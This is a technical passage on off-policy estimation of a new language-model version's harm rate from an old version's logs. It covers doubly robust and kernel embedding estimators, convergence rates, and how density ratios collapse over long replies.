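Zenati and colleagues call $\mu_\pi$ the counterfactual policy mean embedding, because it allows for any policy that chooses responses at random, rather than a single treatment. Their doubly robust estimator starts from the regression prediction and uses the density ratio to correct it:

$$\hat\mu_{\mathrm{DR}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \Big[\sum_a \pi(a \mid x_i)\, \hat\mu(x_i, a) + \frac{\pi(a_i \mid x_i)}{\hat\pi_0(a_i \mid x_i)}\big(k(\cdot, y_i) - \hat\mu(x_i, a_i)\big)\Big].$$

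The sum over $a$ is the regression estimate for context $x_i$, which a language model's developer would approximate with sampled replies. The remaining term is the density ratio times the residual, which is the difference between the logged outcome's features and the regression's prediction for that record. The hat on $\hat\pi_0$ indicates that the old version's response probabilities may be estimates.

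To find the bias, treat $\hat\mu$ and $\hat\pi_0$ as fixed functions, fitted on other records. Given the context and response, the residual has mean $\mu(x, a) - \hat\mu(x, a)$. The old version gives response $a$ with its true probability $\pi_0$, so the expected value of the estimator is

$$\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\sum_a \pi(a \mid x)\, \hat\mu(x, a) + \sum_a \pi_0(a \mid x)\, \frac{\pi(a \mid x)}{\hat\pi_0(a \mid x)}\big(\mu(x, a) - \hat\mu(x, a)\big)\Big].$$

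Subtracting $\mu_\pi = \mathbb{E}_x[\sum_a \pi(a \mid x)\, \mu(x, a)]$ and collecting terms leaves

$$\text{bias} = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\sum_a \pi(a \mid x) \Big(\frac{\pi_0(a \mid x)}{\hat\pi_0(a \mid x)} - 1\Big)\big(\mu(x, a) - \hat\mu(x, a)\big)\Big].$$

Leman and colleagues prove the same formula for the difference between two policies. The bias is the average product of the error in the response probabilities and the error in the outcome model. If either error is zero for every response the new version would give, the bias is zero, which is why the estimator is called "doubly robust".

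When both errors are small, their product is much smaller than either one. In the crisis-line example, the old version gave casual replies 10% of the time, the new version gives them 40% of the time, and harm follows 1% of them. Casual replies therefore contribute $0.4 \times 0.01 = 0.0040$ to the new version's harm rate. Suppose the analyst wrongly estimates the old version's probability of a casual reply at 8% and the rate of harm after one at 0.8%.

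| Estimator | Expected contribution | Bias |
|---|---|---|
| Regression | 0.0032 | −0.0008 |
| Weighting | 0.0050 | +0.0010 |
| Doubly robust | 0.0042 | +0.0002 |

Large errors in the estimated probabilities can make the doubly robust estimate worse than the regression alone. If the estimated probability is a tenth of the true one, the factor in the bias formula is $10 - 1 = 9$, and the doubly robust estimate is nine times as far off as the regression. An analyst with a poor model of the old version's probabilities may do better to use the regression alone.

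A developer that recorded the old version's response probabilities has no such problem. The factor $\pi_0/\hat\pi_0 - 1$ is then zero, and the estimator is unbiased however bad the outcome model is. In practice the factor is only close to zero, especially if the developer recomputes the probabilities later on different hardware. An error of 0.1% per token, always in the same direction, makes the probability of a 500-token reply wrong by about 65%. Storing the probabilities when the model writes the reply avoids this.

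When the probabilities are recorded, weighting alone is also unbiased, so the outcome model serves only to reduce noise. It can do this well for common or predictable outcomes, because the residuals are smaller than the outcomes, but it helps little with rare harms. If a response leads to harm with probability $p$, a harmful record contributes $w$ to the weighted sum and still contributes $w(1 - p)$ after the analyst subtracts a perfect prediction, $p$. The mean squared contribution falls from $w^2 p$ to $w^2 p(1 - p)$, so at $p = 0.01$ even a perfect outcome model reduces it by only 1%. The reduction is larger only if the log contains conversations in which harm was likely and the outcome model can identify them.

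The derivation assumed that the analyst fits the outcome model on separate records. Otherwise, a flexible regression can partly memorise the outcomes it is later compared with, which makes the residuals too small and the correction too weak. Analysts usually prevent this by cross-fitting. They split the log into parts, fit the models on all but one part, evaluate the estimator on the part left out, and repeat until each part has been left out once. With 100 harms in the log, a two-way split means fitting each outcome model on about 50 of them. Zenati and colleagues show that analysts can skip cross-fitting under extra smoothness conditions.

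In their own version of the website simulation, Zenati and colleagues found that the doubly robust estimator did better than kernel regression, and that both did better than the other methods in most settings. They too used a linear kernel on outcomes in this simulation, so the comparison concerns average clicks.

### An example with four records

Suppose a log contains four records from one context. The old version refers the user to a crisis line 80% of the time and gives a casual reply 20% of the time, while the new version does each half of the time. The density ratio is $0.5/0.8 = 0.625$ for a referral and $0.5/0.2 = 2.5$ for a casual reply. Severity runs from 0 to 10, and a score of 7 or more counts as harm.

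The developer wants to estimate the new version's harm rate and the value of its embedding at severity 8. That value is the average similarity between the new version's outcomes and a score of 8, under a Gaussian kernel of width 2. An outcome model fitted on other records predicts a harm rate of 0.10 and an average similarity of 0.13 after a referral, and a harm rate of 0.40 and an average similarity of 0.47 after a casual reply.

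| Response | Severity | Ratio | Harm | Predicted harm | Similarity to 8 | Predicted similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Referral | 0 | 0.625 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.13 |
| Referral | 5 | 0.625 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.32 | 0.13 |
| Casual | 2 | 2.5 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.01 | 0.47 |
| Casual | 8 | 2.5 | 1 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.47 |

Only one record is harmful, so the weighted harm rate is $2.5/4 = 0.625$. For the doubly robust estimate, the regression part is $0.5 \times 0.10 + 0.5 \times 0.40 = 0.25$, and the correction is the average weighted residual:

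$$\frac{0.625(0 - 0.1) + 0.625(0 - 0.1) + 2.5(0 - 0.4) + 2.5(1 - 0.4)}{4} \approx 0.09.$$

The estimate is therefore about 0.34. The embedding works the same way, with similarities in place of harms. Weighting gives

$$\frac{0.625 \times 0.00 + 0.625 \times 0.32 + 2.5 \times 0.01 + 2.5 \times 1.00}{4} \approx 0.68.$$

The doubly robust version starts from $0.5 \times 0.13 + 0.5 \times 0.47 = 0.30$ and adds

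$$\frac{0.625(0.00 - 0.13) + 0.625(0.32 - 0.13) + 2.5(0.01 - 0.47) + 2.5(1.00 - 0.47)}{4} \approx 0.05,$$

for a total of about 0.35.

| Estimator | Harm rate | Embedding at severity 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Regression | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Weighting | 0.625 | 0.68 |
| Doubly robust | 0.34 | 0.35 |

The weighted estimates are high because casual replies make up half of this small log, even though the old version gives them only a fifth of the time. As a result, the ratios add up to 6.25 instead of 4. The extra casual replies affect the doubly robust estimate much less, because it subtracts a prediction for each one. Dividing the weighted sum by 6.25 would also have helped, giving a harm rate of 0.40.

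Doubly robust estimates can fall outside the range of possible values. If the fourth conversation had ended harmlessly, the correction would have been −0.53 and the estimated harm rate −0.28. The outcome model matters this much here because harms are very common in this example. If there were one harm in 100,000 conversations, its predictions would be tiny, and the weighted and doubly robust estimates would both depend mainly on the ratios of the few harmful records.

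The regression prediction $\hat\mu$ is a weighted sum of the logged outcomes' features, so the doubly robust embedding is too. All three estimators can therefore reweight the logged harms but can't add a kind of harm that the log doesn't contain.

### Turning an embedding back into outcomes

An embedding is a list of weights on logged outcomes, some of them possibly negative, and nobody can draw a histogram with negative bars. Kernel herding converts it into an ordinary list of sample outcomes. The estimated embedding is a function of the outcome, $\hat\mu_\pi(y) = \sum_i \beta_i k(y_i, y)$, which is large where the new version's outcomes should be common. Herding first picks the outcome where this function is highest. After that, the $t$-th pick is

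$$\tilde y_t = \arg\max_y \Big[\hat\mu_\pi(y) - \frac{1}{t}\sum_{s=1}^{t-1} k(\tilde y_s, y)\Big].$$

The subtracted sum lowers the score of outcomes that resemble earlier picks, so the samples spread out in proportion to the estimated distribution. For a Gaussian kernel, each pick is the outcome that brings the samples' embedding closest to $\hat\mu_\pi$. The procedure involves no randomness, so running it twice gives the same list. For text, an analyst can't search every possible message but could search only the messages in the log.

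Muandet and colleagues generated 500 herded samples in a simulation where they knew the true counterfactual distribution, and the histogram of the samples looked similar to that of the true distribution. Zenati and colleagues measured the Wasserstein distance between herded samples and the true distribution. When the logged actions depended on the context, the average distance for samples from the doubly robust embedding was 0.086 in one simulation and 0.136 in another, compared with 0.129 and 0.141 for samples from the regression embedding. The reported intervals overlap in both simulations, so the advantage is uncertain. The outcomes in all these simulations were single numbers, and neither group examined rare outcomes.

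Herding can be expected to miss rare outcomes, as a simple case shows. Suppose there are only two outcomes, harmless and severe, with no similarity between them, and that the embedding correctly gives the severe one a probability of $p = 1/100{,}000$. If the first $t - 1$ picks are all harmless, the score of another harmless pick is

$$(1 - p) - \frac{t - 1}{t} = \frac{1}{t} - p,$$

while the score of the severe outcome is $p$. Herding picks the severe outcome only once $1/t$ drops below $2p$, which happens at the 50,001st pick. A developer who looks at 10,000 herded samples is certain to see no severe harm at all, whereas 10,000 random draws from the same distribution would include at least one about 10% of the time.

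The theory behind herding doesn't guarantee that the samples will reflect a rare harm. Zenati and colleagues prove that the MMD between $m$ herded samples and the true distribution shrinks at the rate of the embedding's own error plus a term of order $1/\sqrt{m}$. For 1,000 samples that term is about 0.03, more than 2,000 times the most that a one-in-100,000 harm can shift the embedding. Drawing more samples shrinks this term but not the errors in the estimated embedding, which herding reproduces and which can easily be larger than the rare harm's contribution.

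For rare harms, the weights are more useful than herded samples. The developer can sort the 100 harmful records by how much each adds to the new version's estimated harm rate. If five of them account for most of that rate, reviewers can read those conversations and judge whether the new version would have given the same replies.

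## How fast do the estimates converge, and what does the density ratio do to the rate?

An estimator is consistent if its error shrinks to zero as the log grows. Its convergence rate is how quickly the error shrinks, usually written as a power of the number of records, $n$. For directly observed outcomes, the rate is $n^{-1/2}$. Estimates of the new version's embedding can match that rate only under assumptions about how far the new version departs from the old one, or about how smoothly outcomes depend on conversations.

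### When does kernel regression converge at all?

Muandet and colleagues prove that the regression estimate $\hat\mu_\pi$ is consistent under four conditions. For two model versions, they are:

1. Both kernels are bounded, as Gaussian kernels are.
2. The kernel $\kappa$ on context–response pairs is rich enough to approximate any square-integrable function of those pairs.
3. The density ratio is square-integrable under the old version, meaning that $\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[w(x,a)^2] < \infty$.
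4. The records are independent, and the analyst generates as many new pairs as there are records.

The penalty $\varepsilon_n$ also has to shrink at the right pace. If $\varepsilon_n \to 0$ while $n^{1/2}\varepsilon_n \to \infty$, then

$$\|\hat\mu_\pi - \mu_\pi\| \to 0 \quad \text{in probability.}$$

The probability that the estimate misses by more than any fixed margin falls to zero as $n$ grows. The first limit on the penalty removes the shrinkage towards zero, and the second keeps the regression from fitting noise. A penalty of $n^{-1/4}$ satisfies both, but $n^{-1}$ falls too fast to satisfy the second.

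A Gaussian kernel on vectors meets the second condition, but a linear kernel does not. For conversations, the vectors are text embeddings, so the condition covers only functions of the embedding. If the network maps two different doses of a drug to the same vector, the regression can't distinguish their harms, no matter how many records are in the log.

The third condition can fail even when overlap holds. Suppose two versions differ only in the length of their replies. After each sentence, the old version adds another with probability 0.5 and the new version with probability $q$. Every length is possible under both versions, and the second moment of the density ratio is

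$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[w^2] = \sum_{j \ge 1} \frac{\pi(j)^2}{\pi_0(j)} = \frac{(1-q)^2}{0.5} \sum_{j \ge 1} \Big(\frac{q^2}{0.5}\Big)^{j-1},$$

where $j$ is the number of sentences. At $q = 0.70$, each term is 0.98 times the previous one and the total is 9. At $q = 0.71$, each term is slightly larger than the previous one and the total is infinite. A cap on reply length would make it finite again, but possibly enormous.

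The proof needs the density ratio to be square-integrable because it approximates the ratio by smoother functions and measures the gap in mean square. Without that condition, the regression has no guarantee, but this doesn't show that it fails. The weighted estimator still converges, by the law of large numbers, because the average ratio is 1. But with a Gaussian kernel, its expected squared error is infinite at every sample size. In practice, the estimate can look stable for a long time until one record with a huge ratio moves it.

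### How smooth are the density ratio and the outcomes?

Consistency alone allows convergence to be arbitrarily slow. To obtain a rate, Muandet and colleagues assume that two functions are smooth, in a sense that depends on the kernel $\kappa$. Write $z$ for a context–response pair and consider the operation

$$(Tf)(z) = \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim \pi_0}[\kappa(z, Z)\, f(Z)],$$

which averages a function over the old version's pairs and gives more weight to those similar to $z$. Some patterns $e_1, e_2, \dots$ keep their shape under this averaging and are only multiplied by a number, $\lambda_i$. Broad patterns have large $\lambda_i$, and fine ones, which averaging mostly wipes out, have small $\lambda_i$. A square-integrable function is a sum of such patterns, $f = \sum_i f_i e_i$, and it has smoothness $\alpha$ if

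$$\sum_i \frac{f_i^2}{\lambda_i^{2\alpha}} < \infty.$$

Statisticians call this a source condition. At $\alpha = 0$ the function only has to be square-integrable. At $\alpha = 1/2$ it must belong to the function space of $\kappa$, which already makes it infinitely differentiable if $\kappa$ is Gaussian.

Let $\alpha$ be the smoothness of the density ratio and $\beta$ the smoothness of the map from context–response pairs to outcome distributions, both between 0 and 1. If $\alpha + \beta \le 1$ and the analyst chooses the best penalty, then

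$$\|\hat\mu_\pi - \mu_\pi\| = O_p\Big(n^{-\frac{\alpha + \beta}{2(1 + \beta + \max(1-\alpha,\, \alpha))}}\Big).$$

The symbol $O_p$ means that, with high probability, the error is at most a constant times the expression in brackets. The exponent comes from balancing two errors. The penalty causes a bias of order $\varepsilon^{(\alpha+\beta)/2}$, and sampling noise adds an error of order $n^{-1/2}\varepsilon^{-\max(1-\alpha,\,1/2)}$. A smaller penalty reduces the bias but increases the error from noise, and the best choice makes the two equal.

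The next table converts the formula into errors for the running example of 10 million records, with the constant set to 1.

| Ratio smoothness $\alpha$ | Outcome smoothness $\beta$ | Exponent | Error at 10 million records | Records needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1/4 | 0.018 | 16 times as many |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0.018 | 16 times as many |
| 1/2 | 0 | 1/6 | 0.068 | 64 times as many |
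| 0 | 1 | 1/6 | 0.068 | 64 times as many |
| 0 | 1/2 | 1/10 | 0.20 | 1,024 times as many |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | no rate | – |

The paper's remark after the theorem swaps two of these cases, giving 1/4 for a smooth outcome map with a rough ratio and 1/6 for the reverse. The values in the table come from the formula. At $\alpha = \beta = 1$ the formula would give an exponent of 1/3, but the theorem requires $\alpha + \beta \le 1$, so its best rate is $n^{-1/4}$.

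By this formula, a smooth density ratio speeds convergence more than a smooth outcome map does. The difference may come from the proof, since Muandet and colleagues do not know whether their rate is the best possible.

If it is real, the estimates probably converge slowly for language models. Changing one word of a reply can change its density ratio by a large factor while barely changing its text embedding, so $\alpha$ is probably close to 0. The exponent is then at most 1/6, even if outcomes depend very smoothly on the conversation. With the constant at 1, a developer would get an error of 0.068 from about 215 outcomes observed directly under the new version.

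The analyst also has to choose the penalty without knowing $\alpha$ or $\beta$. At 10 million records, again with constants set to 1, the theorem's penalty is about 0.0003 for a smooth ratio with a rough outcome map and about 0.005 for a rough ratio with a smooth outcome map.

### Faster rates under stronger assumptions

Muandet and colleagues prove that the weighted estimator converges at a rate of $n^{-1/2}$ if the analyst knows the old policy's probabilities and these stay above a fixed floor. Their theorem concerns two treatments, but the argument also applies to any set of responses with bounded density ratios. It requires no smoothness assumption, because the estimator does not generalise from one response to another.

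Zenati and colleagues obtain a different rate for regression, which they call the plug-in estimator. Its error is of order

$$n^{-\frac{c-1}{2(c + 1/b)}}, \qquad 1 < c \le 3, \quad 0 < b \le 1.$$

Here $c$ measures the smoothness of the outcome map, and $b$ measures how quickly the $\lambda_i$ fall; a smaller $b$ means slower decay. The best case, $c = 3$ and $b = 1$, gives $n^{-1/4}$. With $c = 2$ and $b = 1/2$, the rate is only $n^{-1/8}$, or an error of 0.13 at 10 million records. The number of dimensions doesn't appear in the exponent but can affect it through $b$, because there are many more patterns to estimate with a kernel on long text embeddings than with a kernel on a few numbers.

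This exponent doesn't depend on the density ratio's smoothness either. Zenati and colleagues bound the error of the whole outcome model at once, so the bound applies to whatever replies the new version gives. To get this bound, they assume that the outcome map belongs to the function space of $\kappa$, so that what happens after common replies constrains what happens after rare ones. They also assume strong positivity, the fixed lower bound on the old version's probabilities that a language model can't realistically meet. The guarantee holds only in the limit as the number of records grows, so a regression on 10 million records can still make replies unlike anything in the log look harmless.

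Their doubly robust estimator has an error of order

$$n^{-1/2} + r_0(n)\, r_\mu(n),$$

where $r_0(n)$ is the error in the estimated response probabilities and $r_\mu(n)$ is the error of the outcome model. If both shrink at $n^{-1/4}$, their product is $n^{-1/2}$ and the estimator converges as fast as an ordinary average. If the outcome model manages only $n^{-1/8}$, the product is $n^{-3/8}$, or 0.0024 at 10 million records. With recorded probabilities $r_0$ is zero, and the rate is $n^{-1/2}$ whatever the quality of the outcome model.

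| Estimator | Main assumptions | Best rate | Error at 10 million records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighting (Muandet and colleagues) | Known response probabilities, above a fixed floor | $n^{-1/2}$ | 0.0003 |
| Regression (Muandet and colleagues) | Square-integrable density ratio, smooth ratio or outcome map | $n^{-1/4}$ | 0.018 |
| Regression (Zenati and colleagues) | Strong positivity, very smooth outcome map | $n^{-1/4}$ | 0.018 |
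| Doubly robust (Zenati and colleagues) | As in the row above, and a product of errors no larger than $n^{-1/2}$ | $n^{-1/2}$ | 0.0003 |

If all constants are 1, regression at its best rate would need $10^{14}$ records to reach the error that weighting reaches with $10^7$, which is 10 million times as many.

### What the constant hides

The table makes weighting look far better than regression, but a rate describes only how the error changes as the log grows. The size of the error also depends on the constant, and for weighting the constant contains the density ratio. With a Gaussian kernel and known probabilities, the expected squared error is exactly

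$$\mathbb{E}\|\hat\mu_w - \mu_\pi\|^2 = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[w^2] - \|\mu_\pi\|^2}{n}.$$

The squared norm $\|\mu_\pi\|^2$ is at most 1, so when the density ratios are large, their second moment determines the error. This second moment, $\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[w^2]$, equals $\mathbb{E}_\pi[w]$, the average density ratio over the responses the new version would give.

In the crisis-line example, the new version gives referrals 60% of the time (ratio 0.67) and casual replies 40% of the time (ratio 4). The second moment is $0.6 \times 0.67 + 0.4 \times 4 = 2$, and the typical error at 10 million records is at most 0.00045. If the old version gave the casual reply only once in 1,000 times, its ratio would be 400, the second moment would be about 160, and the typical error would be about 0.004. The rate is $n^{-1/2}$ in both cases, but the second error is about nine times the bound on the first.

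If the second moment is large enough, regression has a smaller error than weighting despite its slower rate. When regression's error is exactly $n^{-1/4}$, this happens once the second moment exceeds $\sqrt{n}$, which is about 3,200 for 10 million records. When the error is $n^{-1/6}$, the threshold rises to $n^{2/3}$, or about 46,000. Both thresholds are large for a choice between two replies but small for whole replies of several hundred words.

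Regression has hidden constants too. One factor in the bound of Muandet and colleagues is

$$\Big(\sum_i \frac{w_i^2}{\lambda_i^{2\alpha}}\Big)^{1/2},$$

where $w_i$ is the amount of pattern $e_i$ in the density ratio. At $\alpha = 0$ this is the square root of the second moment. For larger $\alpha$ it grows, because the $\lambda_i$ are at most 1 for a Gaussian kernel. Suppose the ratio contains one fine pattern with $w_i = 1$ and $\lambda_i = 0.0001$. That pattern alone makes the factor at least 1 at $\alpha = 0$, 100 at $\alpha = 1/2$ and 10,000 at $\alpha = 1$. An analyst who claims the fast rate $n^{-1/4}$ on the strength of $\alpha = 1$ then has a bound of about $10{,}000 \times 0.018 = 180$, although the MMD between two distributions under a Gaussian kernel is never more than about 1.4. The log would need $10^{16}$ records before the bound fell to 1.

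### A limit on every estimator

Wang, Agarwal and Dudík (2017) proved in *Optimal and Adaptive Off-policy Evaluation in Contextual Bandits* that no estimator can avoid the second moment in the worst case. They studied the average outcome, $v^\pi$, rather than an embedding. The limit also applies to embeddings under a kernel that compares harm categories, because a harm rate is an average outcome and such an embedding can't be more accurate than the harm rates it contains.

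Their proof concerns the minimax risk,

$$R_n = \inf_{\hat v}\, \sup_{D}\, \mathbb{E}\big[(\hat v - v^\pi)^2\big].$$

The contexts and the two policies are fixed. For each estimator $\hat v$, one finds the outcome distribution $D$ on which it has the largest mean squared error, and the minimax risk is the smallest of these worst cases over all estimators. Let $R(x,a)$ be the highest average outcome allowed for a given context and response, and $\sigma^2(x,a)$ the highest variance. If the contexts have a continuous distribution, so that none occurs twice, then for a large enough log

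$$R_n \ge \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[w^2\sigma^2] + \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[w^2R^2]}{700\,n}.$$

Weighting and the doubly robust estimator reach this limit up to a constant factor, so no estimator can improve on how their worst-case error depends on $n$ or on the density ratio, though the constant might be improved. Suppose the crisis-line probabilities with a second moment of 160 hold in every context, no context repeats, and each reply either certainly causes harm or certainly doesn't, so that $R = 1$ and $\sigma = 0$. With 10 million records, the bound implies that any estimator's typical error is at least 0.00015 in the worst case, while weighting guarantees a typical error of at most about 0.004. The smallest achievable worst-case error could be anywhere between these two values, which differ by a factor of about 26.

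Estimation is hard even when each context–response pair always leads to the same outcome. Wang and colleagues construct the worst case by deciding at random, separately for each pair, whether it leads to harm, and then fixing that outcome. The analyst never sees the same pair twice, and one pair's outcome carries no information about another's. The log therefore looks exactly as it would if harm occurred at random, and is just as hard to learn from.

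If contexts repeat often, the analyst can average the outcomes of each pair. Wang and colleagues explain that the $R^2$ term then disappears, as earlier work had shown for a single context, and that regression does better than weighting. Conversations hardly ever repeat word for word, apart from short openings such as a greeting, so developers generally face the harder case.

### What does a smoothness assumption buy?

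The worst case gives neighbouring conversations unrelated outcomes, and a smoothness assumption rules this out. If similar conversations have similar outcomes, an analyst can learn the average outcome $r(x,a)$ from similar records even when no record repeats. Wang and colleagues cite earlier results showing that, with a consistent outcome model, the best achievable mean squared error for large $n$ is

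$$\frac{1}{n}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[w^2\sigma^2] + \mathrm{Var}_x\Big[\sum_a \pi(a \mid x)\, r(x,a)\Big]\Big),$$

where $\sigma^2$ is now the actual variance of the outcome. The density ratio multiplies only the part of the outcome that remains random once the context and response are known.

How much this helps depends on the kind of harm. Suppose a coding assistant's command wipes a disk whenever it contains a certain path. The text determines the outcome, so $\sigma = 0$ and the density ratio drops out. If overlap holds and the log is large enough for the outcome model to have learned the rule, the typical error in the harm rate with 10 million records is at most 0.00016, however different the two versions are. The outcome model can learn the rule only from logged commands that contain the path or closely resemble it.

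Smoothness helps much less if 1% of users are injured after a casual reply and nothing in the conversation indicates which ones. As in the doubly robust estimator, even a perfect outcome model then removes only about 1% of the squared error that the density ratio causes. Most injuries that depend on a user's circumstances outside the chat are unpredictable in this way.

Wang and colleagues (2017) doubt that smoothness is usable in practice. They argue that simple outcome models are often badly biased, and that the errors of flexible ones shrink too slowly except in small dimensions. Their argument concerns models that learn only from the log. An outcome model built on a language model already contains information about drug doses and shell commands, which could make it accurate with far fewer records. The rates above don't account for this, so a developer would have to measure such a model's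 accuracy on held-out harms.

### Switching between weighting and regression

Large ratios cause most of the variance, so the SWITCH estimator of Wang and colleagues uses weighting only for responses with a ratio up to a threshold $\tau$, and uses the outcome model alone for the rest. A variant called SWITCH-DR replaces the weighting with the doubly robust estimator. The threshold caps the influence of any single record but introduces a bias equal to the outcome model's average error on the responses above it.

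They choose $\tau$ by minimising an estimate of the variance plus an upper bound on the squared bias. The bound assumes the largest possible error in the outcome model. They converted 10 standard classification data sets into logs by treating labels as actions and rewarding correct labels. On these logs, SWITCH-DR did better overall than weighting, regression and the ordinary doubly robust estimator, with some differences in mean squared error of several orders of magnitude.

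For rare harms, this cautious rule would seldom switch. In the version of the crisis-line example with a ratio of 400, any threshold below 400 means using the outcome model for the casual replies, which make up 40% of the new version's responses. If the developer assumes only that harm rates lie between 0 and 1, the bound on the squared bias is $0.4^2 = 0.16$. The variance of weighting is at most $160/10^7 = 0.000016$, so the rule would not switch. If the developer could justify assuming that no casual reply has more than a 2% chance of leading to harm, the bound would fall to $(0.4 \times 0.02)^2 = 0.000064$, which is still four times the largest possible variance of weighting.

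## What happens to the density ratio when each action is a long text?

In the crisis-line example, the model chooses between two replies, and the largest density ratio is 400. A real reply has hundreds of tokens, and the two versions can differ a little at each one.

### A product of small differences

Since the probability of a reply $a = (a_1, \dots, a_T)$ is the product of its token probabilities, the density ratio is a product too:

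$$w(x,a) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \rho_t, \qquad \rho_t = \frac{\pi(a_t \mid x, a_{<t})}{\pi_0(a_t \mid x, a_{<t})},$$

where $a_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before position $t$. To find the second moment, average over the last token first:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[w^2] = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\Big[\rho_1^2 \cdots \rho_{T-1}^2\; \mathbb{E}\big[\rho_T^2 \mid x, a_{<T}\big]\Big].$$

Each token ratio averages 1 under the old version, so its average square is at least 1. If that average square is at least $1 + \delta$ at every position, whatever tokens came before, then multiplying the bounds over all $T$ tokens gives $\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[w^2] \ge (1+\delta)^T$. *VESPO* (Shen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes the same exponential growth when training a language model on replies from an older copy of itself.

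Even a small $\delta$ can make the second moment of the ratio very large for long replies. Suppose that at each position the old version picks between two tokens with equal probability, while the new version picks one of them 55% of the time. The second moment per token is $0.55^2/0.5 + 0.45^2/0.5 = 1.01$. If the tokens are independent, the second moment of the whole ratio is about 145 for a 500-token reply and about 21,000 for a 1,000-token reply.

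Dividing the number of records by the second moment gives the effective sample size, the number of unweighted records that would give the same precision. The table shows the effective sample size for 10 million records.

| Second moment per token | 100 tokens | 500 tokens | 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.001 | 9.0 million | 6.1 million | 3.7 million |
| 1.01 | 3.7 million | 69,000 | 480 |
| 1.02 | 1.4 million | 500 | less than 1 |

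With one severe harm per 100,000 conversations, 69,000 unweighted records would contain 0.7 harms on average.

The density ratio is even harder to use for models that reason before they answer. The probability of the visible reply is a sum over every line of reasoning that could have led to it, and nobody can compute that sum. The developer therefore has to use the ratio for the reasoning and the reply together, which can run to thousands of tokens. At 10,000 tokens, even a second moment of 1.001 per token leaves only about 460 effective records.

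An analyst estimates the effective sample size from the logged weights as $(\sum_i w_i)^2 / \sum_i w_i^2$, and this estimate can be far too high. In the two-word example, a typical 1,000-token reply contains 500 of each word and has a ratio of $0.99^{500} \approx 0.007$. The replies that contribute most to the second moment contain the favoured word about 600 times. The old version writes a reply with that many about twice in 10 billion attempts, so a log of 10 million will almost certainly have none, and the estimate will usually be several times larger than the true value of 480.

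### Why truncated sampling produces exact zeros

Deployments that discard unlikely tokens typically use top-k or top-p sampling. Top-k sampling keeps the $k$ most likely tokens at each position. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$. Both methods set the probability of every other token to zero and rescale the probabilities of the kept tokens so they sum to one.

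If the old version would have discarded even one token of a reply, the whole reply has probability zero under that version. Suppose each token the new version writes has a 0.1% chance of being one that the old version would have discarded. Then the old version could not have produced about 39% of the new version's 500-token replies, or 63% of its 1,000-token replies. These zeros violate the probability floor that the theorems of Zenati and colleagues and the weighting theorem of Muandet and colleagues rely on. The weighted estimate also omits any harm that follows replies the old version could never have written.

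The rescaling matters for the replies that remain. If the discarded tokens held 1% of the probability at each position, omitting the rescaling would make a 500-token reply look about 150 times less likely under the old version than it was.

### How far effective sample sizes fall in practice

The 1.01 is invented, but measured collapses are at least as severe. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) used 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare anonymous models. Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model, served as the old version.

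| New version | Effective sample size | Records out of 4,961 |
|---|---|---|
| Same model and prompt, different random seed | 26.2% | 1,300 |
| Same model, changed system prompt | 0.6% | 30 |
| Larger model (Llama 3.1 405B) | 0.7% | 35 |
| Deliberately unhelpful configuration | 0.4% | 20 |

The first row should read 100%, since the policy didn't change. Landesberg and Narayan computed the probabilities by feeding each finished reply back through the model, and they suspect that mismatched tokenisation and randomness in the provider's servers caused the shortfall. The same errors must account for part of the loss in the other rows, so a developer who stored the probabilities when the replies were generated should do better. But changing only the system prompt cut the effective sample size by a further factor of about 40.

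The collapse can also happen with a small, fixed set of actions. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (Pei, Bo and colleagues, 2026) evaluated treatment policies on the records of 500 intensive-care patients. Every four hours a policy chose one of 25 combinations of fluids and blood-pressure drugs, and each patient had about ten such decisions. Even with each decision's ratio capped at 20, the effective sample size for a language model without special training was 2.1 out of 500, and a single patient carried 63% of the total weight.

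A numerical policy trained to imitate the doctors did little better, at 2.46, although the cap affected only 0.19% of its ratios. Its small departures from the doctors' estimated behavior compounded over a patient's stay. The estimates were poor as a result. For a policy that picked treatments at random, the doubly robust estimate was −1.50 on a scale from −1 to 1.

### Capping or shrinking the weights

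The usual remedy is to clip the weights by replacing every ratio above some cap with the cap itself. *Stable Asynchrony* (2026), which also concerns training, notes that practical systems clip, truncate or mask extreme weights even though this introduces some bias.

Clipping biases the weighted estimate of harm downwards. In the variant of the crisis-line example where the old version gives the casual reply once in 1,000 times and the new version gives it 40% of the time, the old version causes about 10 harms per 10,000 conversations and the new version causes 46. With a cap of 50, each casual reply counts as 50 instead of 400, and the estimate for the new version is about 11, which hides almost all of the increase. Dividing by the sum of the clipped weights raises the estimate only to 17.

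A gentler method raises every ratio to a power between 0 and 1. *Target-ESS Tempered Policy Optimization (TETPO)* (2026) picks the largest power that still reaches a chosen effective sample size. In the two-word example with 1,000 tokens, taking square roots raises the effective sample size from 480 to about 810,000. But the square roots are the correct weights for a different model, one that picks the favoured word 52.5% of the time, about halfway between the two versions. The estimate is more precise, but it is an estimate for that model, which nobody plans to release. Shen and colleagues show more generally that any function of the ratio, used as a weight, implicitly defines some other distribution over replies.

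Some training methods take the $T$-th root of the ratio, where $T$ is the number of tokens in the reply, so that long replies don't get extreme weights. For a 1,000-token reply, this brings nearly every weight close to 1, so the estimate is practically the old version's own average. This bias is a bigger problem in a harm estimate, where it directly shifts the result, than in training, where a biased weight distorts one update among thousands and later updates can make up for it.

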